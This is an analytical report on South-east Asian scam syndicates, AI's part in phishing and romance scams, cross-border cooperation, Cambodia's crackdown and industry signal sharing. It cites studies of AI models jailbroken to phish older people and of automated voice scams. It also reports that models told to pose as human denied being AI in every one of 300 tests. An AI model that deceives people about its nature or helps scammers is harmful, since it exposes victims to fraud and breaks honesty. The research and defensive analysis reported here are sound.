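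Phishing trials have involved more people, but they mostly measure clicks. In a 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people, mainly from universities, into four groups. In the group sent ordinary spam, 12% clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for both emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

The emails that AI tailored to each recipient therefore did as well as the experts' single email, which invited everyone in their group to join a research project. The individual research that AI makes cheap produced no extra clicks in this trial, though it would probably matter more with a more varied audience. The researchers' estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from their economic model of large campaigns, not from criminals' financial records.

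Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, which is 4.5% of the emails sent. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI phishing can fool older people, but not that it fools more of them than human-written phishing does. A click also does not necessarily lead to a loss. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

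The best evidence that AI can persuade people to give away money comes from charity fundraising. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. However, the appeal was honest, and participants could lose only the £1 the researchers had just given them.

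The same researchers' experiments on political opinions suggest that the AI's advantage comes from writing longer replies faster. Elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words in about 95 seconds each, while the AI averaged 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

A chatbot posing as a lonely stranger has to accept the same restriction, because nobody can type 294 words in a second. Gressel and colleagues told their agent to write messages of 10 to 30 words. AI's greatest strength as a persuader is therefore of little use in romance-baiting, though it could help in a fake customer service chat, where long, instant answers look normal. But a syndicate would still gain a lot from software that only equalled champion debaters, since its own workers are mostly people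 with a script and a few weeks' training.

False claims also worked about as well as true ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers tested it again about four and a half months later. This fading matters little for most scams, since GASA found in 2025 that two thirds of them took place within 24 hours of first contact.

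Researchers know less about voice scams. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system that combines a language model with synthetic speech and a telephone connection, and reports that it obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates in controlled experiments. These experiments show that automated calls are feasible, but they don't measure how many people would stay on the line with a real one. Some newer tests have no human targets. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether AI models will run an advance-fee scam, but models play both sides of every conversation, so it can't show whether a person would pay.

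### Evidence from real scams

In 2024 UNODC reported that mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups in South-east Asia had risen by more than 600% in the first half of the year on the online platforms it monitored. Much of this was presumably advertising by sellers, so it doesn't show that crimes rose by the same amount. UNODC's *Emerging threats* (2025) covered AI and automation in the region's cybercrime, including highly personalised phishing. Koroleva reported that UNODC's July 2026 assessment documented generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud. These publications show that Asian syndicates use AI, but not how much more they steal because of it.

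AI companies can see some of this use directly. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and Anthropic has described similar action against misuse of Claude. "Malicious networks" covers more than scammers, and closing a network's accounts does not reveal how much its victims lost. Both companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant. Reporting by Reuters supports the insiders' accounts more directly. Heiding and Lermen, who worked with its journalists, write that they documented cases of criminals abducting people, holding them in South-east Asian scam centres and forcing them to use language models on their targets.

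Evidence of AI use is weaker outside the syndicates. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground forums, found little direct evidence of AI being used to defraud consumers or companies. Forum users mostly discussed news reports about voice cloning and deepfakes, and disagreed about how well cloning worked. The study suggests that only more professional groups use AI seriously for deception, which is consistent with the interviews from the compounds.

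*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) examined scam messages that people had posted on Reddit. Scams that begin by inviting a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT became widely available. But the researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones, and scam compounds were also expanding in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

Surveys of the public have a similar problem, because people may miss convincing AI or mistake ordinary recordings for it. For *Scammed and changed* (2026), LSEG, which sells fraud-risk services, surveyed 7,000 people in China, Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia. About one in five said they had encountered AI-generated scam content, such as voice clones, deepfakes and fake chatbots, in the past year. Only 23% said a scammer had targeted them personally in the past two years, so many of the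 encounters were probably with advertisements or videos aimed at everyone.

In GSMA's survey of six South-east Asian countries, nearly nine in ten people recognised at least one form of AI used in scams, according to Xinhua's *Nearly half of ASEAN scam cases remain unresolved* (2026). This figure measures awareness, so it can include people who have read about a deepfake of a company director but never encountered a scammer who used one.

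The closest thing to an official measurement comes from the FBI, whose report on 2025 was the first to count complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned AI. PPC Land gives the totals, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the amounts for investment scams, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, gives the losses by age.

| | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
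|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | US$20.9 billion | US$893 million | 4.3% |
| Mean loss per complaint | US$20,700 | US$39,900 | – |
| Losses to investment scams | US$8.6 billion | US$632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses of people aged 60 and over | US$7.7 billion | US$352 million | 4.6% |

The mean loss was almost twice as high when a complaint mentioned AI, but this doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative. Investment scams accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses, and they cause large losses with or without AI. Older people suffered 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so there is little sign here that AI is especially dangerous to them.

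The FBI acknowledged that its AI figures might be too low, iTnews reported, and they almost certainly are, because a victim may notice a strange face in a video but not that ChatGPT translated the messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that the FBI also considers synthetic content increasingly hard to detect, so victims will probably miss more of it. The figures may also wrongly include some complaints that mention AI only because the fake investment was supposedly an AI trading program.

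Applying the American share to GASA's total would give AI-related losses of about US$6 billion in Asia. Counting every scam by a team that used ChatGPT would give a far larger sum, because, according to the insiders, nearly all of the compounds' takings would qualify. The two sums differ almost entirely because of what counts as AI-related, and neither is an estimate of how much AI added to losses.

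### Reasons to doubt a large effect

These figures make it hard to attribute the rise in American losses to AI. Reported losses grew by 26% in 2025, or about US$4.3 billion. Even if all the AI-related losses happened only because of AI, and there had been none the year before, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase. AI that victims didn't notice could explain more of it, but so could better-organised syndicates or victims being more willing to report.

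Singapore's records also support this. Researchers have best demonstrated AI's low cost for phishing, yet phishing losses there fell by 68% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Losses to scammers impersonating officials, who should find a cloned voice or a fake video useful, fell by 32%. AI may have kept these losses from falling further, but other influences were evidently stronger.

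The compounds also still rely on people. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than paying for AI models by the message. That may have changed, since the interviews ended in 2025 and the researchers expected the price of AI to keep falling. A photograph in the South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026) shows booths that scammers had used for calls from a compound in the Cambodian border town of O'Smach. The booths are lined with acoustic foam, which software would not need to make calls.

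Recruitment is perhaps the most telling evidence that AI translation has not removed the need for people who speak victims' languages. The industry still advertises for speakers of French, Spanish and Italian, according to *Asian Online Scam Victims Lost Upto $114 Billion In 2025*, although ChatGPT already let insiders write to victims in all three with native-level fluency. Syndicates may want the speakers for telephone calls, or for the last stage of the scam, when a victim hesitates and a wrong word could lose the money.

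In every insider's account, senior staff took over once a victim trusted the scammer enough to invest. They judged how much the victim could pay and dealt with any doubts, and syndicates considered this work too important to automate. Cheaper conversations bring in more money only if these specialists can handle the extra victims. Syndicates could train more specialists, so this limit is likely to slow the growth of losses rather than stop it.

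The prevalence of phone calls is a weaker argument against AI's importance in scams. Calls remain the most common way scammers reach people in GASA's survey, and most of the evidence on AI is about text. But GSMA found that messaging apps were the most common channel in South-east Asia, at 41% of scam experiences, and systems like ViKing show that AI can also make calls.

Laundering capacity could limit the effect of AI more firmly. If a syndicate can move only US$1 million a month without attracting attention, finding twice as many people willing to send it money won't double its income. But Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than US$75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, and UNODC's rising estimates of losses suggest that laundering capacity has grown. Fortune (2026) reported that criminals were using new technologies to launder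 money as well as AI to steal it. Laundering may hold back a small group, but the large syndicates don't seem to have reached a fixed limit.

These doubts are mainly about how large AI's effect has been so far. By 2025 AI was helping workers in the compounds write better messages in more languages, which very likely brought in some extra money. The experiments suggest that the effect could become much larger if syndicates let AI run whole conversations, because most of their staff do work that AI can already do reasonably well.

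### AI as a defence

Defenders can use the same models. Saiyasombut interviewed Gogolook's Jeff Kuo in Bangkok for a report that presented AI as a potentially powerful tool against online fraud. Gogolook sells protection against scams, so its optimism is weaker evidence than measured results, which are mixed.

AI scam detection has produced its best results on phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, most of them AI-written, and it identified 97.25% as suspicious. It also passed all 18 legitimate emails, but 18 is too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 18. At that rate, someone who received 100 legitimate emails a day would see 15 false warnings and would soon ignore them.

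Romance-baiting is much harder to detect, because most of the conversation is harmless. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google on 250 simulated week-long conversations of this type, written by GPT-4.1. None of the filters correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but for the wrong reasons, such as classing a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

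Detection depended heavily on the type of scam. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, which contain threats or requests for money. The filters from OpenAI and Google missed these too, because their developers had designed them mainly to catch abusive language. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that checks whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. A company could do this only if it could see the whole conversation, but scammers often move victims between apps.

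Asking the other person whether they are an AI doesn't help much. The researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then asked each model five such questions 20 times. The models denied being AI in all 300 cases. Developers may have changed this behaviour in newer models, but a syndicate could switch to a freely downloadable model and remove the restriction.

Software can also warn people during a scam. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trained language models on 22,712 examples from 571 scam cases to infer what a caller was trying to do and explain it to the user. In a simulated phone scam, people who had this help became significantly more suspicious than control groups did. This is promising for scams that depend on rushing the victim. A trial with real customers would also have to measure how much money they kept and how often the software made them distrust a genuine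 call from their bank.

The low cost of detecting scams with AI doesn't automatically offset the low cost of using AI to deceive people. Heiding and Lermen point out that criminals can test their messages on the same models that defenders use and rewrite them until they pass. But defenders also have information that criminals can't easily change, such as the age of a bank account or a sudden change in a customer's payments. AI that examines payments may therefore stay effective for longer than AI that examines wording.

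### What would settle the question

Police could learn much more about AI's role in scams from the phones and computers they seize in compounds than from victims' complaints. For a random sample of victims, investigators could record whether the workers used AI, at which stage, and how much each victim lost. They could then compare teams in the same compound that ran the same type of scam but differed in how heavily they used AI. Because ChatGPT was so common by 2025, they might need files from 2022 and 2023 to find enough teams that didn't use it.

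If an AI company closed the accounts of a syndicate whose cryptocurrency wallets investigators were already watching, a fall in the syndicate's income over the next few weeks would indicate how much AI had been contributing. The syndicate might open new accounts within days, so the test would work best if several companies acted together.

Syndicates' demand for workers would be another useful measure. If AI is mainly replacing people, advertisements for chat workers should become rarer while losses stay about the same. If it is mainly helping each worker steal more, recruitment should hold steady while losses rise. Police raids also affect recruitment, but they should affect it about equally for every language. So if advertisements for people to write in Polish fell while those for Polish-speaking callers held steady, that would be good evidence that AI was taking over the writing.

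## Whether cooperation between governments reduces the losses

GASA argues for cooperation because a scam's victim, the worker who writes the messages, the server and the bank account may be in four different countries, and no police force has powers in all of them. GASA's *From Vienna to Global Action* (2026) attributes the fragmented response to legal and practical barriers. UNODC evidently also supports cooperation, since it co-hosted three international conferences on fraud between December 2025 and September 2026. At the first, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said scams revealed "a collective vulnerability that no country can address alone", Newsday reported.

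Agreements between governments can reduce scam losses only if they change what police, courts and banks do, including in the countries where scam syndicates work.

### Where a cross-border case stalls

In a hypothetical case, a retired engineer in Osaka meets a woman online and, over two months, pays US$50,000 into an investment site she recommends. The woman is a persona run by a trafficked worker in Cambodia. The money goes to a bank account in Hong Kong that its owner has rented to the syndicate behind the scam, then to a cryptocurrency exchange in a third country, and then through a chain of digital wallets.

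The engineer discovers the fraud when he can't withdraw his money, and he reports it to the police in Osaka. They can get the payment details from his bank, but they can't order a bank in Hong Kong to freeze an account. They have to ask the police there, and by then the account is probably empty.

The cryptocurrency can be easier to trace, because most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer. That record doesn't include the owners' names, however, and launderers move stolen money across thousands of wallets before it enters the formal economy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025). To find out who cashed out the engineer's money, the police need the exchange's customer records. The exchange may insist on an order from a court in its own country, which usually requires a formal request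 from one government to another. That request can take months, and the transfers take only minutes.

If the exchange still holds some of the money, a court can freeze it. Even then the engineer may wait years, because money from many victims has passed through the same wallets and the court must decide who owns what is left. The criminal investigation depends on police in Cambodia finding the compound and being willing to raid it.

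A treaty could speed up requests for records. It would help less in the first hours, when police in Osaka need an officer in Hong Kong who will act on a phone call. It also couldn't make an unwilling police force carry out a raid.

### What governments have signed

Most of the agreements since October 2025 are declarations, which create no legal duties.

| Agreement or meeting | What binds | What governments only declared |
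|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Hanoi, October 2025 | The whole treaty, for countries that ratify it, once 40 have done so | – |
| Bangkok joint statement, December 2025 | Nothing | 26 aims, including sharing evidence and tracing money |
| Two documents from the Vienna fraud summit, March 2026 | Nothing | A call to action and a framework for work with companies |
| Phnom Penh conference, September 2026 | Nothing in the opening speeches | Calls for joint efforts |
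| ASEAN–US principles and work plan, Manila, November 2026 | Nothing | Ten principles for work between governments and companies |
| East Asia Summit statement, Manila, November 2026 | Nothing | Joint investigations and help with freezing money, within national laws |

The UN convention is the only new treaty on the list. Signing it doesn't oblige a country to apply it, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's 2000 convention on organised crime already obliges most governments to help one another, but the scam industry grew enormously while that treaty was in force. Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, said in Vienna that countries needed no new mechanisms because UNODC, Interpol and regional bodies already provided them, according to The Nation's *Sihasak* (2026). He said the difficulty was making them work together.

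The Bangkok conference of 17 and 18 December 2025 drew 338 participants from 58 countries and the European Union, but not Cambodia, according to Thairath's *Cambodia Absent from Anti-Scammer Meeting* (2025). By 26 December, only seven countries (Thailand, Bangladesh, Nepal, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, Cyprus and Egypt) and one company, TikTok, had endorsed the conference's main document, the joint statement of the Global Partnership against Online Scams (2025), according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The statement sets no deadlines, and members promised only to "consider" its most ambitious idea, a joint task force to dismantle scam centres.

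Cambodia's absence showed that other disputes can get in the way of cooperation. CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines* reports that during a border conflict, Thailand bombed several Cambodian casino and hotel complexes that it claimed were scam centres. In February 2026 Cambodia's foreign minister told the UN Human Rights Council that the fight against scams must rely on cooperation, not unilateral foreign police or military action, according to *Cambodia Calls for International Cooperation Against Online Scams* (2026) by AKP, the Cambodian state news agency.

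The Vienna summit of 16 and 17 March 2026 was much larger, with over 1,300 participants from more than 100 countries. According to the Bangkok statement, Britain and GASA funded the summit, so GASA helped pay for a UN event that supported its own approach. The Nation reported that the summit produced two documents, a call to action against fraud and a framework for partnership between governments and companies.

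Ten countries and six companies and industry bodies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, then agreed on how to apply the framework. The commitments in their text, the UK government's *Operationalising a Global Public-Private Partnership on Fraud*, are hedged. Governments "will seek to" reduce barriers to sharing information, and companies will classify fraud as a breach of their rules "where possible". The ten countries include Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States, where many victims live, but not Cambodia, Myanmar or Laos, where the scam compounds are concentrated. *Strengthening the Global Fight Against Fraud and Scams* (Kight and Jagueneau, 2026), by two GSMA officials, endorses the framework and also asks governments to favour innovation over strict regulation.

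At a summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, a week after GASA published its estimate, leaders of the eleven-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted ten principles on scams with the United States. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines called this an "immediate result" of the summit (Nuval, 2026, *Adoption of anti-scam principles key outcome of ASEAN-US Summit*). But ASEAN's digital ministers had already endorsed the same American-led principles that year (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2026). The leaders gave the principles more political weight and added a work plan.

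The East Asia Summit, which includes the United States and China, adopted its own statement the same day. The statement encourages joint investigations where appropriate and cooperation in tracing, freezing and recovering criminals' money, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). It also lists corruption among the causes of scams, which is frank for a text every government present had to agree to.

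ASEAN's new plan for 2026–2035 calls for joint investigations and better intelligence sharing, but it relies on each government to carry it out, according to DW's *ASEAN members closing ranks as cyberscam threat escalates* (2026). ASEAN had made similar promises before, when its ministers adopted ASEAN's declaration on cybercrime and online scams (2025) in September and its leaders adopted ASEAN's declaration on criminal fugitives (2025) in October. More practically, its digital ministers endorsed a guide that includes a regional mechanism for tracing where scams come from. Mario Masaya of the US-ASEAN Business Council argues that ASEAN's working group on scams also needs its own funding and a broader mandate.

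### Sanctions and seizures

Sanctions have had clearer effects than declarations. In October 2025 the United States designated Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates, as a transnational criminal organisation and sanctioned 146 people and companies connected to it. US prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Britain also imposed sanctions, according to DW's *Has Cambodia really cut cybercrime by half?* (2026). The United States moved to seize cryptocurrency linked to Chen, which Loughlin (2025) valued in the billions of dollars.

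These measures require banks and companies under US or British law to freeze the assets of anyone on the list and stop doing business with them. Many banks elsewhere comply too, to avoid losing access to US dollars.

Chen had advised Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, and Hun Manet's father and predecessor, Hun Sen. Three months after the sanctions, Cambodia extradited him to China. In July 2026 the European Union imposed its own sanctions on Prince Group, another Cambodian group called Jin Bei, and an armed group in Myanmar. In August Cambodia's central bank revoked the licences of three commercial banks that were already under US sanctions.

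The sanctions probably influenced Cambodia, but China was also pressing it, and many victims of Cambodian scams are Chinese. Hun Manet has said he did not know what Prince Group was doing and that he wants to stop scams because they drive away tourists and investors.

Sanctions and seizures make scams less profitable for syndicates, but they help past victims only if courts return what the authorities seize. Chen's extradition to China makes a US trial unlikely in the near future, so foreign investigators may never learn what he knows about the people who moved the money.

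The United States has continued its prosecutions. It set up a Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025. The New Lines Institute (2026) called this a step in the right direction but argued that governments should also pursue the industry's financial and political backers. In April 2026 the strike force announced charges against two Chinese nationals who had managed a compound in Myanmar and tried to open another in Cambodia, according to Asia Sentinel's *US Cyberscam Crackdown May End Cambodian Honeymoon*.

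### Raids and deportations

Thailand led a crackdown on scam centres near its borders in early 2025. By March 2026 it had helped send home more than 13,200 trafficking victims from over 40 countries, according to Sihasak. That is about 4% of the 300,000 or more people UNICRI believes work in the industry. In August 2026 Thailand and Myanmar's military government agreed to act against centres along their border and disrupt the centres' finances. Myanmar's parliament had already voted for the death penalty for people who run scam centres.

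Cambodia began its own campaign in July 2025 and has published much larger numbers, though they are hard to reconcile.

| Figures published | Sites | Foreigners who left | Suspects facing court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | – | Over 210,000 "voluntarily", and another 30,000 arrested and deported | – |
| June 2026, as quoted by Amnesty International | Over 250 closed | 13,039 deported | 1,089 |
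| August 2026 | 624 raided | 58,266 rescued and deported | 3,477 |

The number of deportations in the June report is less than half the number Cambodia gave in March. The government may have counted different groups, such as everyone with an expired visa in one total and only suspected scammers in the other. Without definitions, nobody can tell how fast the campaign progressed.

The August figures in ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) imply that Cambodia deported about 17 people for every suspect it put in pretrial detention. The authorities detained nearly 30,000 suspects, or about 48 per raided site, but put fewer than six per site in pretrial detention. That could be a good result if those suspects ran the sites, but the total doesn't distinguish bosses from guards.

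The departure of 210,000 people from Cambodia within nine months matters most for losses. That number is more than two thirds of UNICRI's minimum estimate of 300,000 people for the whole industry. Either many of those who left had nothing to do with scams, or the industry is far larger than that minimum, or a huge number of experienced scammers became available to employers elsewhere.

### Whether Cambodia has eradicated large compounds

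In August 2026, Cambodia's anti-scam commission announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale scam operations, and officials said no compounds remained, according to Reuters' *Cambodia says no online scam compounds remain, experts skeptical* (2026). Scams could continue even if every large compound closed, so whether the compounds have closed and whether the scams have ended need separate tests.

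There is fairly good independent evidence that most large compounds have closed. In *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Mahtani (2026) described entire floors empty in towers overlooking the Mekong. In September, journalists toured closed sites, including one that had housed up to 20,000 workers, according to AsiaOne's *Cambodia hosts anti-scam summit, seeking to showcase crackdown* (2026). That tour is weaker evidence because the government chose what to show. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese charity that helps trafficking victims, reported a drastic fall in calls for help, which would be much harder for a government to stage.

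Mark Taylor, a former head of an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, is one of the harshest critics of the government's claim to have dismantled scam compounds, but he accepts part of it. In August he said confidence in the government's announcement was "severely misplaced". A month later, according to ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026), he said Cambodia had "indeed closed most of the large compounds" but had done comparatively little about the criminal organisations or the elites who protected them.

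Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence against the government. Amnesty had confirmed 86 scam compounds by the end of April 2026 and found evidence that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of them since July 2025. Abuses continued afterwards at three of the 24. At another seven compounds, large numbers of people escaped or were released by managers, with no reported police presence.

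Amnesty interviewed 73 survivors from 20 compounds. Managers told one woman to get into a car because the police were coming, then had her driven across the country to another compound. The authorities had investigated the first compound in 2022. None of the 73 said the government had recognised them as trafficking victims, although Amnesty believes they all met the legal definition.

Cambodia rejected Amnesty's report, according to Interaksyon's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centers still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The report can't disprove the August announcement, because Amnesty's research ended four months earlier and Amnesty acknowledged that the authorities had probably acted at more compounds than it could verify. But it gives good reason to distrust the number of raids as a measure of success, because a compound can keep operating after a raid.

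The claim that no scam operations remain is almost certainly false. Blue Dragon still receives calls, and analysts quoted in Kiripost's *Senior Official Says No Online Scam Compounds Remain, Raising Questions Over Evidence* (2026) said small sites were hiding large networks. Hun Manet himself told the Phnom Penh conference in September that syndicates were trying to split into smaller, decentralised operations. Cambodia seems to have closed most of its large compounds but has not shown that it closed them all.

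The Cambodian government could settle much of this by publishing a list of the 624 sites it raided, with the date and result of each raid. Amnesty and others could then compare it with their own lists and visit the sites. Asialink's *Cambodia’s crackdown on scams needs a concrete and durable strategy* also calls for regular public reporting, independent verification, and prosecutions regardless of the suspects' social standing.

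### Why syndicates survive crackdowns

Scam syndicates can move when governments act against them. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *US-ASEAN Cooperation Critical for Combatting Cybercrime and Financial Scams in ASEAN* (2025) cites UNODC findings that syndicates went deeper into remote areas with weak government after the Thai-led crackdown of 2025. Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds* reports that China had earlier concentrated on networks in northern Myanmar and turned to Cambodia once the police had dismantled those networks or they had relocated. A syndicate needs phones, computers, scripts and staff, which are easier to move or replace than a drug laboratory or a factory.

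A syndicate that moves after a raid still loses equipment and rent, some of its workers escape, and its conversations with victims stop halfway. If it lost two months of work a year this way and didn't make up the time, its takings would fall by about a sixth. Repeated raids could therefore reduce victims' losses even if they never destroyed a syndicate, but one large raid with no follow-up would have only a brief effect.

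Corruption weakens raids further. Loughlin describes compounds on land owned by politically connected businessmen, foreign operators who received citizenship and honours, and investigations that officials quietly dropped. Amnesty found probable collusion between managers and local authorities, including at least four cases in which managers moved people to avoid the police. Residents around Phnom Penh saw many workers leave before the authorities arrived, according to NYSEAN's *Raids across Phnom Penh and Surrounding Areas Disperse Scam Workers*. In the Miami Herald, Julia Dickson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called most of Cambodia's crackdowns "quite performative".

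Cambodia has long denied that senior officials are complicit, and it said in its August statement that it had taken legal action against officials who were involved. But The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reports hardly any arrests of the powerful people whom the United States has linked to scams. The money at stake gives them strong reasons to resist. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that scams brought in more than US$12.5 billion a year in Cambodia, about a third of the size of the formal economy.

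Cambodia's parliament passed a law in March 2026 that allows sentences of up to life in prison. When Hun Manet outlined the law, he also proposed fines of up to US$1,000 per illegal worker. UNODC's 2024 estimate implies that each worker takes at least US$91,000 a year, so the maximum fine would be about 1% of that. The prison sentences could deter people who own or run compounds, but only if they believe a court would convict them.

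Corruption also makes it risky for a foreign police force to give local police the address of a compound, because they may warn its managers. The foreign force may do better to share evidence with a few officers it trusts, or to go after money and suspects in countries where the syndicate has no protection. The United States took the second approach with its sanctions on Prince Group, which could restrict the group's access to banks without asking Cambodia to carry out raids.

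### Whether losses have fallen

Recorded losses fell in at least one place, Singapore, after the crackdowns began. They were about a sixth lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first. The Thai-led raids began early that year and the Cambodian campaign began in July, so the timing is roughly consistent with the crackdowns having reduced losses.

The rest of the pattern fits less well. According to Amnesty, thousands of people, and possibly many more, left Cambodian compounds between December 2025 and April 2026. If these departures had greatly reduced scams against Singaporeans, losses should have dropped again in early 2026, but they hardly changed. Investment scams, a speciality of the compounds, fell by only 5% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while job scams fell by 45%. The crackdowns may have helped, but the records don't show that they did, and Singapore was also taking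 its own measures against scams.

Elsewhere losses rose despite earlier crackdowns. The UN's estimate for 2025 was well above its estimate for 2023, and Americans' reported losses to online crime grew by 26% in 2025. Neither figure is a fair test of Cambodia's campaign, because most of it came later. GASA's totals can't show whether losses fell either, because it changed its method between surveys. They would also miss one of the main benefits of cooperation, freezing and returning stolen money, because GASA counts losses before any recovery.

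Even closing every scam site in Cambodia would have a limited effect on the region. An expert group convened by the United States Institute of Peace estimated that romance-baiting scams, which it called pig butchering, earned US$63.9 billion worldwide in 2023. Cambodia's US$12.5 billion is about a fifth of that. The two estimates may not cover the same scams, but they suggest that most of the industry would remain even if no operators moved elsewhere.

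To show that a crackdown reduced losses, researchers would have to compare syndicates that it hit with similar ones that it didn't. Suppose investigators are watching the cryptocurrency wallets of two groups of syndicates, and each group takes US$50 million a month from victims. Police then close the first group's compounds. Its monthly takings fall to US$20 million, while the second group's rise to US$60 million.

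The usual method subtracts the second change from the first, which would suggest that the raids reduced losses by US$40 million. But if the second group earned its extra US$10 million by hiring workers who had fled the raids, that figure wrongly includes the relocated earnings as part of the reduction. In that case, the raids saved victims US$20 million a month, because their total losses fell from US$100 million to US$80 million. Researchers would therefore have to track where the workers went as well as how much the closed compounds lost.

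Police could also compare types of scam. A crackdown on compounds should reduce losses from romance-baiting much more than losses from fake online shops, which one person can run from home. If both fell equally, a new banking rule or a change in how victims report would be a more likely cause. Losses would also have to stay down for more than a few months, because syndicates need time to rebuild.

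UNODC's estimate for 2026 will be the first to cover the months after the mass departures from Cambodia. It will be useful only if UNODC covers the same countries and uses the same method as for 2025, and publishes the reported losses and reporting rates used to calculate the total.

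## Whether banks, telecoms operators and platforms should bear the losses

Companies can act against scams without waiting for foreign police to raid a compound. Banks can hold payments, platforms can remove advertisements and telecoms operators can block text messages. People disagree about how to get them to do enough. GASA has put much of its effort into voluntary sharing of information about scammers. Others want a liability rule, a law or code that makes a bank, telecoms operator or online platform bear a scam loss if it failed in a duty. GASA doesn't reject such rules, and its *Singapore’s Shared Responsibility Framework* presents one as a global model.

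The best argument for sharing information about scams is that it can stop a scam before anyone pays, whereas a refund comes after the loss and leaves the scammer with the money. Sharing also helps against scams that use several companies' services, because a payment company that recognises a scammer's website can warn the platform carrying advertisements for it. Companies can agree to do this in pairs, but a Meta manager quoted in *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early* (Salivio, 2026) said such a deal normally takes two years.

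### How the Global Signal Exchange works

The Global Signal Exchange, launched in January 2025, replaces these separate deals with one network. GASA and the DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit company, started it with Google as a co-founder. Oxford Information Labs now owns it.

A signal is information that points to a scam, such as a web address, an email address, a phone number or a cryptocurrency wallet. Contributors to the exchange include Visa, Amazon, Britain's National Crime Agency and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Some signals come from scambaiters, volunteers who keep scammers talking to waste their time and learn about them. The exchange uses AI to extract web addresses and wallet details from the screenshots these volunteers collect.

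Slides by the Global Signal Exchange (2025) describe it as an aggregator that retrieves data from many sources and lets members report back when they have removed something or found a false alarm. The exchange doesn't block anything itself. According to GASA's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange*, each contributor chooses who receives its data, which makes it easier for a police force or a bank to take part.

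Most of the work happens before and after a signal passes through the exchange. In Singapore, according to GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots* (2026), when GovTech's software finds a malicious website, it looks for related ones with the same owner, page titles or other shared material. A classifier then assesses each site. If its confidence is very high, the system can have browsers block the site and can issue a legal order without a police officer's review. Analysts check the doubtful cases.

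GovTech also sends web addresses to the exchange. Meta can then look for Facebook pages and accounts linked to those sites and remove them, while other members search their own services.

People in Singapore can report a phone number through ScamShield, a government app, and the authorities check it. The app blocks or flags scam calls and messages, and the police can have a telecoms operator cut off the line. The Singapore Police Force says it disrupted more than 47,500 mobile lines in the first half of 2026.

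### What sharing has achieved

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, says that GovTech has shared over 180,000 signals through the exchange, and that other members have used them to find and remove over 80,000 new "scam enablers". Of these, 30,800 were accounts, pages and the like on Facebook and Instagram. On average, fewer than one enabler was removed for every two signals shared.

In the exchange's own showcase, described in New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026), the National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses. Google traced them to a criminal network in West Africa, and the investigation led to action against nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites. That is about 600 accounts and websites per signal, over a thousand times GovTech's average. The exchange presumably chose this case for its success, so GovTech's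 results are a better guide to what an ordinary signal achieves.

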